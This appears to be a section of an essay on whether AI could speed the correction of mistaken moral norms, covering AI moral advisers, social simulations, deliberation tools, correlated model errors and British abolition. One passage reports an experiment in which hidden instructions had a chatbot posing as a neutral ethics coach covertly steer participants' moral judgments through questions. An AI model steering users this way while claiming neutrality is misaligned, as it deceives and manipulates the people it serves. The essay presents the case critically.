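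### Checking a moral view for inconsistency

People can sometimes find a moral mistake without new facts, by noticing that two of their judgments conflict. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose an AI that would help people do this. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would take each user's own principles and values into account. It would aim to help the user reach reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together.

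For example, a man may believe that adults can live as they like if they harm nobody, but also blame his niece for not wanting children. If an AI adviser points out the conflict, he might stop blaming her. He might instead reply that she does harm others, because someone has to pay for her pension, and evidence could help settle whether he is right. But he could also be consistent by dropping his principle and blaming everyone who departs from custom, so pointing out the conflict does not establish which belief he should change.

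*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) also proposes using AI to help correct moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias, with the allocation of donated kidneys as its test case. For instance, a surgeon who believes that a patient's race should not matter could learn that she ranks otherwise identical patients differently by race. Such correction works best when people already accept the principle they are violating.

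An AI adviser that starts from its user's principle is little help when that principle is wrong. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that such an adviser could become an echo chamber for its user's views. It also argues that people who let AI make their moral decisions could lose the ability to make them, much as Mill feared would happen to people who merely follow custom.

A Socratic assistant would avoid some of this by asking questions and leaving the user to draw conclusions, but questions can also steer people. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, hidden instructions described the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". To steer a participant toward a stricter rating, the instructions told it to raise serious considerations "through questions and comparisons". A participant would have had trouble telling it from an honest Socratic assistant.

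### Moral discovery by argument

Some writers expect AI to do much more than refine people's existing views. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates perhaps a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. The blogger thinks that even if those AIs failed, they would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

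The post argues that philosophy needs no physical experiments, so progress could be quick. It also points out that people know things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with signs of great age. Evolution gave people this ability as a by-product of selecting them for reproduction. AI developers could aim for it directly, so they might do better. If this is right, premise 2 is wrong about some mistakes, because a good enough argument could expose a bad norm before anyone had lived under it.

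Other writers have similar hopes. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that people reflect on their moral commitments only occasionally and superficially, while an AI that outperformed all humans could audit its past judgments and revise them systematically. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress more modestly, as doing better by a given moral objective with the same resources. By that definition, AI could bring progress even if no morality is uniquely correct.

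Bentham's Bulldog concedes the most serious difficulty, which is that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, so an AI with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. The argument also applies mainly to norms that are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Philosophy cannot establish, for example, how many childless people will have regrets at seventy. *Meta-ethics and AI* predicts that the ethics of such an AI will diverge from human ethics, perhaps so far that people could no longer understand it and so could not tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

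### Testimony that institutions miss

Far simpler tools could help people report harm they already feel. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI that interviews people by voice. It talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering a fixed list of topics and asking follow-up questions based on their answers. One question invited them to talk about any times they or people close to them had been arrested. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. One person reading at 250 words a minute would need more than eleven working weeks to read them all, but a model can search them much faster.

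The same method could help in the silent commune described earlier, where most parents privately objected to the norm and few said so, although these interviews were not meant to uncover bad norms. If an interviewer talked to all the parents in confidence and published how many objected, every parent would learn that most of them did. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar existing tool, Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on short statements. This shows where they disagree without forcing their views into one consensus.

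The method depends on trust. A parent who suspects that the commune's leaders will read the transcripts will repeat the official view, and the published total will make the false consensus look better supported than before. Babies cannot give interviews. Testimony also helps only if someone is willing to act on it, and no one was when patients resisted compulsory sterilisation.

### Simulating a norm before people live under it

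Unlike testimony and records, a good simulation would not require somebody to suffer first. Park and colleagues used their interviews to test whether a model can stand in for a particular person. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about each participant and asked it to predict the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Participants took the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

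| Method of prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model with both sources predicted participants' answers more than 90% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again. But the extra information did not improve its predictions in five real-money games involving trust, generosity and cooperation. The simulated people made choices closer to the ones that earn the most than the real people did. This is a bad sign for predicting moral conduct, since following many norms means giving up something you could have had.

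Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. They built each "digital twin", a simulation of one person, from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, simulations based only on demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the average correlation between human and twin was only 0.20. The twins' average answers also missed the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error of a poll of ten people. A newer model might do better, but on these questions interviewing real people would have been far more informative than simulating them.

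A norm's effects also depend on how people respond to each other, so researchers have built societies of simulated agents. They make one change, such as introducing a universal basic income, and compare results over many runs. *Law in Silico* (2025) reports that crime rates in its simulated society came close to real ones. However, *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) finds that agents' responses vary only one-twentieth as much as people's. Agents also respond less to general norms, such as a tradition of mutual help, than to explicit signals, such as a recommendation from an authority.

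Too little variation can ruin a forecast of whether a norm will spread. In the earlier example, support for a norm averaged 45 with a standard deviation of 20, and the 40% of people whose support was above 50 followed it. If the agents had the right average but one-twentieth of the standard deviation, practically none of them would follow it. If the one-twentieth refers to the variance instead, 13% would follow it, which is still far too low.

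The results can also depend on the simulation's design. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small, arbitrary choices of model or prompt may greatly change the outcome. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that the agents' environment, including who sees which messages, matters as much as the agents.

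*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reports that researchers often check simulations by comparing them with Twitter or Reddit data, or by repeating experiments that others have run with people. Nobody has such data for a norm that no community has tried. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) argues that agents can only mirror norms that people have already established, because they cannot reinterpret norms. Simulations are therefore least reliable for the new norms that worry the traditionalist most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses and prepare field experiments. For example, a simulation could suggest which harms to measure first when a real community tries the norm.

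### Helping groups deliberate

Once people have evidence and testimony, they still have to discuss what they mean. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), looks for statements that a divided group can endorse. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members see the leading statements, choose one and criticise it, and the machine repeats the process using their criticisms. This takes about 15 minutes per question.

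The simulated election favours compromise. For example, five neighbours might disagree about blaming parents whose six-year-olds play outside alone. Two rank "always blame them" first, "blame them only if the street is dangerous" second and "never blame them" last. Two have the opposite order. The fifth ranks the middle statement first. The middle statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first.

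In tests published in 2024, the machine's statements won more support than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred them just over 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the findings with a representative British sample. The statements at first reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. This is useful for finding errors because only a few people may feel a norm's harm.

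But common ground can be wrong. If nearly everyone in a town accepts a mistaken norm, a statement that nearly everyone can endorse will probably reflect that norm. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the critic Volpe, who notes that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A group that becomes less divided may stop exploring alternatives too early, as Zollman's researchers did. A mediator meant to expose mistakes could publish the strongest objection next to the agreed statement. People would still need time to read it, and *Habermolt* identifies human attention as the remaining limit on such systems.

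### Detectors with the same blind spots

If a norm pervades the text a model learned from, the model may treat it as common sense. *Time Machine Experiments* gives examples from Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930. When given a sentence to complete about striking or spanking a child who misbehaves, Talkie produced "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". These answers show what a moral adviser built from the period's text might have told people in 1930, though they do not establish what people then believed.

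A model trained on old text can also invent evidence for a prejudice. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, one of the Polish models wrote about Jews in Galicia in the style of a demographer. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, the number of Jews in the whole province at only 82,000.

Asking models from several companies catches fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes grow more similar as models become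 more capable.

This weakens any system that relies on several models to check a norm. If each of two models misses a share *q* of moral mistakes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two models each miss 20% of moral mistakes, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of three companies' models, though some of the models may have already seen some of the answers. If moral misses had a correlation of 0.78, both models would miss 16.5% of the mistakes, so the second would add little. The 16.5% is only an illustration, because there is no agreed list of moral mistakes on which to test the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting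 companies may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to build AIs that reason in deliberately different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the best performers about morality. If AIs with very different methods agreed, that would be some evidence that they were right. The evidence would be stronger if they had also learned from different text, since different methods can start from the same mistaken intuitions.

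Models trained on old text offer another kind of independence. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to keep modern ideas out of the model they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. To teach it to answer questions, they used replies made almost entirely of words from the historical source passages. They also point out that Talkie could name the American president of 1936, so later knowledge had leaked into it. When an old model and a current one disagree about a norm, one of them may have a blind spot that the other lacks. The disagreement does not show which, but it gives people a question to investigate.

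Such contact can also make people reflect. In *Time Machine Experiments*, 240 British and American adults talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral judgments. Those who talked with Talkie reported more reflection, averaging 4.15 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.43 for the GPT-5.5 group. Beforehand, they thought that people a century ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Afterwards, that difference disappeared because their opinion of the past changed. Their opinion of the present stayed the same, so the experiment gives no evidence that an old model would help people notice today's mistakes.

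### One norm from adoption to reversal

The norm against letting young children play outdoors alone illustrates where AI could save time. The durations below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the norm causes anxiety in adolescence and that a neighbouring region still allows such play.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Young children grow into anxious teenagers | 10 | 10 |
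| Clinics record enough cases to show a rise | 2 | 1 |
| Somebody suspects the norm | 4 | 1 |
| Researchers compare the two regions | 2 | 1 |
| Total detection delay | 18 | 13 |

AI tools shorten the work of recording, suspecting and comparing from eight years to three, but researchers must still wait ten years to interview a five-year-old at fifteen. If the norm takes 20 years to reach half the population, then on the earlier logistic curve, cutting the total delay from 18 years to 13 lowers the share of people who hold the norm when the signal arrives from 39% to 17%. If AI also helps the norm reach half the population in two years, nearly everyone holds it by the time the signal arrives, with either delay.

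A defender could answer that early signs of harm would shorten even the longest stage. An AI interviewer might find after three years that children kept indoors are lonely, and loneliness might predict later anxiety. But someone first has to show that it does, which takes the full ten years unless older studies have already followed children for that long. A defender could also argue that a child has a claim to some freedom whether or not confinement makes her anxious, and people who accept that argument don't need any results.

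Even a clear signal does not end the norm. By year 13, schools may have banned unaccompanied walks home, companies may sell supervised activities, and officials may have punished parents who broke the rule. All of them have reasons to dispute the finding and can use AI to do it. Tessler and colleagues give an example of how long reform can take even when the people in charge consult everyone affected. In the early 2000s, the experience of American patients suggested that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Public consultation produced a widely praised ten-factor formula, but it took 20 years. A faster mediator would have shortened only the time spent deliberating.

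An essay from Forethought argues for giving important decisions to reflective AIs that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought, instead of locking in current human ones. This might get past the people who profit from a bad norm. But it would also take decisions away from the voters, juries and parents who ended some of the mistaken norms described earlier, and leave correction to systems that may share each other's errors.

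A better defense is that early detection catches a norm while the interests behind it are still weak. When 17% of people hold a norm, fewer schools and businesses depend on it than when 39% do, and most parents can still remember doing otherwise. But this advantage also depends on slow adoption. If the norm spreads in two years, the bans and businesses will have been in place for a decade before the first teenagers seek treatment for anxiety.

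## The harm done while correction is slow

If a norm is mistaken, people go on suffering under it while society waits for better evidence before changing it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that this harm is probably very large. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many members of society. Slavery qualifies because people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced share the blame. He gives two reasons to think that Western societies are unknowingly committing such a wrong now.

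### Two reasons to suspect an unnoticed wrong

The first argument is historical. Nearly every known society has oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, and many of those responsible apparently thought they were behaving well. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They didn't realize how much further they had to go, and Williams thinks the same is true of people today.

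This argument is stronger if past societies are separate trials. If all of *n* trials went wrong, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one will too at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With 100 independent societies, the chance is 99%. If those societies took their morals from only three traditions, they count as only three trials, and the chance falls to 80%. It may be lower still for a society that has learned from its predecessors' mistakes. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. Williams, who is not a historian, admits that his survey of the past is largely an impression.

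Williams also judges the past by present values, but this isn't circular, because his argument doesn't depend on those values being right. If they are right, nearly every earlier society was badly wrong, and if they are wrong, his conclusion follows immediately. A traditionalist can accept this and still think the blind spot is recent. Williams himself includes divorce among the possible catastrophes, since each year more than 800,000 American couples break a solemn promise to stay together.

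His second argument is that there are too many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, 95% sure that the American rate of imprisonment is not, and equally sure about 13 other practices. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95^15 = 46%

If there is a 5% chance of being wrong about each of the 15 practices, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 54%. Williams chose the 5% for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 1% doubt about each practice, the chance is only 14%. The result also depends on how the errors are related. At 5% doubt, the chance falls to 5% if one flaw in people's reasoning would make all 15 judgments wrong together, and rises to 75% if no two of the catastrophes could be real at once. Williams expects the true figure to be high because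 the full list is longer and many of its items exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

Both arguments assume that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Williams says that denying this would defeat them, but this concedes too much, because people can also be wrong by their own standards. The parents who put babies to sleep on their fronts were, since they wanted to keep the babies safe. People who reject objective moral truth can therefore still worry about undiscovered mistakes of this kind, though they will have fewer possible catastrophes to worry about.

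Neither argument identifies the mistaken practice. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 15 practices is sound, and abolishes one at random, has a 95% chance of abolishing a sound one. Williams therefore wants societies to find their mistakes sooner and stay able to act on what they find, rather than change norms faster for its own sake.

Finding a mistake usually takes several kinds of knowledge. A philosopher may know that killing conscious beings needlessly is wrong, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make a net that spares them. Dolphins don't benefit until the three talk to each other and someone persuades the fishermen or the legislature.

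Acting on the knowledge of a moral error takes spare money and laws that people can change. In 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if enough states had ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. He makes the same complaint about Prohibition, because writing the ban into the Constitution made it hard for better-informed successors to undo.

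AI tools that search for harm could help with the first of these aims, but a chatbot that only spreads new norms quickly does not help with either.

### How long British abolition took

Tam writes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that until the 1770s, only a tiny fraction of Britain's elite and clergy opposed slavery. Most people regarded the slave trade as a necessary evil. Organised national opposition began in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society to abolish the trade.

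| Year | Event | Years since 1787 |
|---|---|---|
| 1792 | The House of Commons votes for gradual abolition of the trade | 5 |
| 1807 | Parliament bans the trade | 20 |
| 1833 | Parliament passes an act to abolish slavery in most British colonies | 46 |
| 1834 | The act takes effect but fully frees only young children | 47 |
| 1838 | The apprenticeship of former slaves ends | 51 |

Walvin (2007), in *The Emancipation Movement in Britain*, writes that the 1807 vote to abolish the slave trade took "the best part of 30 years", probably because he counts earlier campaigning. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, treats the 1792 turn to gradual abolition as a distinct stage of the campaign. The trade remained legal for another 15 years.

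Emancipation was gradual as well. McDonald explains in *Between Slavery and Freedom* that only children under six became free immediately on 1 August 1834. Everyone else had to work for their former owners as apprentices for four to six years. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* describes this labour as part of the owners' compensation. Field workers owed 40.5 unpaid hours a week, and the arrangement was due to last until 1840.

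The number of people affected can only be estimated. British ships carried tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic in a typical year of this period. Assuming 30,000 a year, they carried about 600,000 people into slavery in the 20 years between the society's founding and the ban, and many of those people died as a result. Roughly 800,000 people were still enslaved in the colonies when the 1833 act took effect, not counting those who had died in slavery since 1787.

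Slow correction was not guaranteed to end slavery, even if it eventually did. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, reports his view that there was no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent campaigns across history. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. By then, very different societies had practised slavery for thousands of years, and that experience alone had not ended it.

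### Why Anderson credits protest

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". A University of Bath blog post about the lecture, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, recounts that Newton was devout while he captained slave ships and tortured captives. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Anderson concludes that powerful people easily mistake what benefits them for what is right, and keep doing so until someone contests it.

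In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can call a moral change progress without assuming the answer. She proposes judging the process that produced the change. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it came from learning, and people can learn by reducing their biases or through experiments in living, the method Mill recommended. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast episode from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, compares this kind of moral inquiry to science.

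Anderson (2014) also argues, in *The Quest for Free Labor*, that such experiments correct moral bias better when everyone affected helps to design them and interpret the results. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour after slavery. She finds that in each place, freed people's participation gave them more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have.

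Tam's summary of Anderson's work describes how white observers judged emancipation. They saw food production fall and freed people refuse long hours, and concluded that these people could not handle freedom. Anderson argues that freed people were switching from sugar to crops they could eat, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, much as the observers would have done themselves. Emancipation had in effect tested whether freed people could handle freedom, but the people judging the results had a stake in the answer.

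Good principles were not enough to prevent this. The French philosopher Condorcet thought slavery violated universal human rights, yet he favoured gradual emancipation because he imagined freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge. Anderson blames Condorcet's privilege and isolation from the people he was writing about.

She therefore gives most of the credit to what she calls contention, meaning active mass resistance such as boycotts, disobedience and rebellion. Contention forces powerful people to answer arguments they could otherwise ignore, and it gives them information about the people they rule. In the French Caribbean and the American South, enslaved people ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violence. In response, authorities eventually granted them some rights, including free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about abuse.

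Her account fits the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than the ban on the trade in 1807. Tam points out that most participants in the early British movement were white Britons, who signed petitions and boycotted sugar. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, which has studied the campaign for lessons about advocacy, historians agree that the threat of uprisings played no major part in the 1807 vote, and opponents of abolition invoked that threat more than supporters did. The organisation also says that a later uprising in the South American colony of Demerara made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. By the 1820s, enslaved people in many colonies were taking complaints against their owners to magistrates. The case files reached London, where abolitionists used them to argue for immediate emancipation.

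Tam explains 1807 differently. In her account, many Britons arguably knew that slavery was wrong but went along with the trade because they associated it with the nation's standing. Abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that British honour required them to end it. If she is right, Williams's first remedy would have helped little, because people already had the knowledge and needed to see each other as ready to act on it.

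Social movements can also promote mistakes. As the University of Bath's post notes, they may be reactionary, and they may fail. The campaign for Prohibition drew support from women who could not vote and whose husbands drank. Their grievance was real, but the national ban caused harms of its own. When people protest a norm that hurts them, their protest is therefore better evidence that something is wrong with the norm than that a particular replacement will work.

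### Why moral mistakes last

The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes mistakes that last through exclusion, where others ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from those that last through false consciousness, where the oppressed have accepted society's judgment and do not complain. Compulsory sterilisation mainly involved exclusion, since officials discounted patients' objections. A mother who bound her daughter's feet because she thought natural feet were shameful may be closer to false consciousness.

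Exclusion and false consciousness need different remedies. When people are excluded, their complaints have to reach someone who must answer them. For false consciousness, Kitcher wants societies to review systematically which ideals they teach to which groups, without waiting for a complaint. A chatbot could help with such a review by telling a girl how women live elsewhere. But if its default answers repeated the ideals she had grown up with, it could also make her less likely to complain.

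Individual psychology also slows correction. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* points to motivated reasoning (reasoning toward the conclusion one wants) and to false beliefs that persist after people have seen evidence against them. Detecting errors faster will not solve either problem by itself. A slave trader who wanted to believe that captives were well treated could dismiss another report of their suffering.

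Some victims cannot contest how they are treated. Williams raises the possibility that killing a pig is wrong in proportion to how conscious the pig is. If a pig were a hundredth as conscious as a human, killing 100 million pigs a year, roughly the number killed in the United States, would be comparable to killing a million people. Because pigs cannot petition for themselves, neither Anderson's method nor a comparison of how contented farming communities are would reveal such a mistake unless people spoke on the animals' behalf.

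### The traditionalist's reply

A traditionalist can accept that old norms do harm and still prefer them to untried ones. People who have lived under a norm for generations know roughly how bad it gets and have found ways to soften it, while nobody knows how bad a new norm could be. Society can still adopt an improvement later, but some mistakes, such as forced sterilisation, are permanent.

Williams's own proposals give this reply some support. He suggests that societies consider living more austerely to fund science, giving up some privacy so that researchers can collect data, and spending less on medical care for the old and dying. He concedes that such extreme measures might need reversing one day. The eugenicists of 1907 were also confident that science had shown them an urgent problem. But Williams also recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to renew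 them. A traditionalist could support that safeguard, provided the laws do nothing irreversible before they expire.

The claim about known harms is weaker, because people know only about the harms that someone has reported and others have believed. British consumers knew the price of sugar, but few knew much about the slave ships. When the people a norm hurt had no voice, its long survival shows only that those who could have changed it found the harm bearable, not that the people it hurt did.

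The harm done by waiting can also be permanent. A captive who died at sea in 1800 because Parliament had not yet abolished the slave trade lost as much as anyone has lost through a hasty reform. The traditionalist must therefore show that hasty reforms cause more permanent harm than delays do. That was not true of abolishing the slave trade, though it may be true of some proposals, such as dismantling a working system of courts.

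Part of the reply still holds when the victims had no voice. Ending a bad norm doesn't settle what should replace it, and the first replacement may also be bad, as apprenticeship was. This is a good reason to test new rules and to let the people who suffered under the old rule judge the results, but it doesn't justify keeping the old rule until the tests are finished.

### When speed pays: an illustration

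The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a share *p* of proposed norm changes are sound and the rest are unsound. Moving fast brings a sound change *T* years earlier, and each of those years is worth *b*. It also lets in unsound changes that a slower process would have stopped, and each of these does harm *h* a year for *D* years before people reverse it. Speed pays on average if

p × bT > (1 − p) × hD, that is, if p > hD / (bT + hD)

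| Yearly harm compared with yearly benefit | Years gained on a sound change (*T*) | Years an unsound change lasts (*D*) | Share of changes that must be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Equal | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Double | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| Equal | 20 | 67 | 77% |

Britain banned the slave trade 20 years after the founding of its abolition society, and Indiana repealed its last sterilisation law 67 years after passing its first. A society that can undo a mistake within a year gains from faster change even if its reformers are usually wrong. If undoing a mistake takes two generations, more than three-quarters of the changes have to be sound for faster change to help.

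Williams's arguments concern the chance that some existing norm is wrong, so they do not supply *p*, the chance that a proposed change is right. Suppose a society has 100 norms, of which 10 are bad. If reformers replace norms at random, at most 10% of the changes will be sound on average, which is far too few to make speed worthwhile when *D* is 15. Suppose instead that victims complain about 8 of the 10 bad norms, and other people complain about 8 of the 90 good ones. If reformers replace only those 16 norms, up to half of the changes will be sound, which is enough. Listening to the people a norm hurts can therefore make speed worthwhile, although the share of sound changes falls to 25% if only half of the replacements for bad norms work.

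The formula assumes the slower process stops every unsound change. If it stops only half of them and delays the rest, the threshold in the first row drops from 43% to 27%.

The 43% threshold also leaves out permanent harm. If each unsound change causes permanent harm equal to 20 years of benefit, the threshold rises to 64%. If each delay to a sound change causes just as much permanent harm, the threshold falls back to 47%. Permanent harm is a reason for caution only to the extent that haste causes more of it than waiting does.

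The formula also treats *D* as independent of speed, although fast and uniform adoption may make a norm harder to reverse. It also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. In 1800, another year of caution about the slave trade benefited a British merchant and harmed the captives on his ship.
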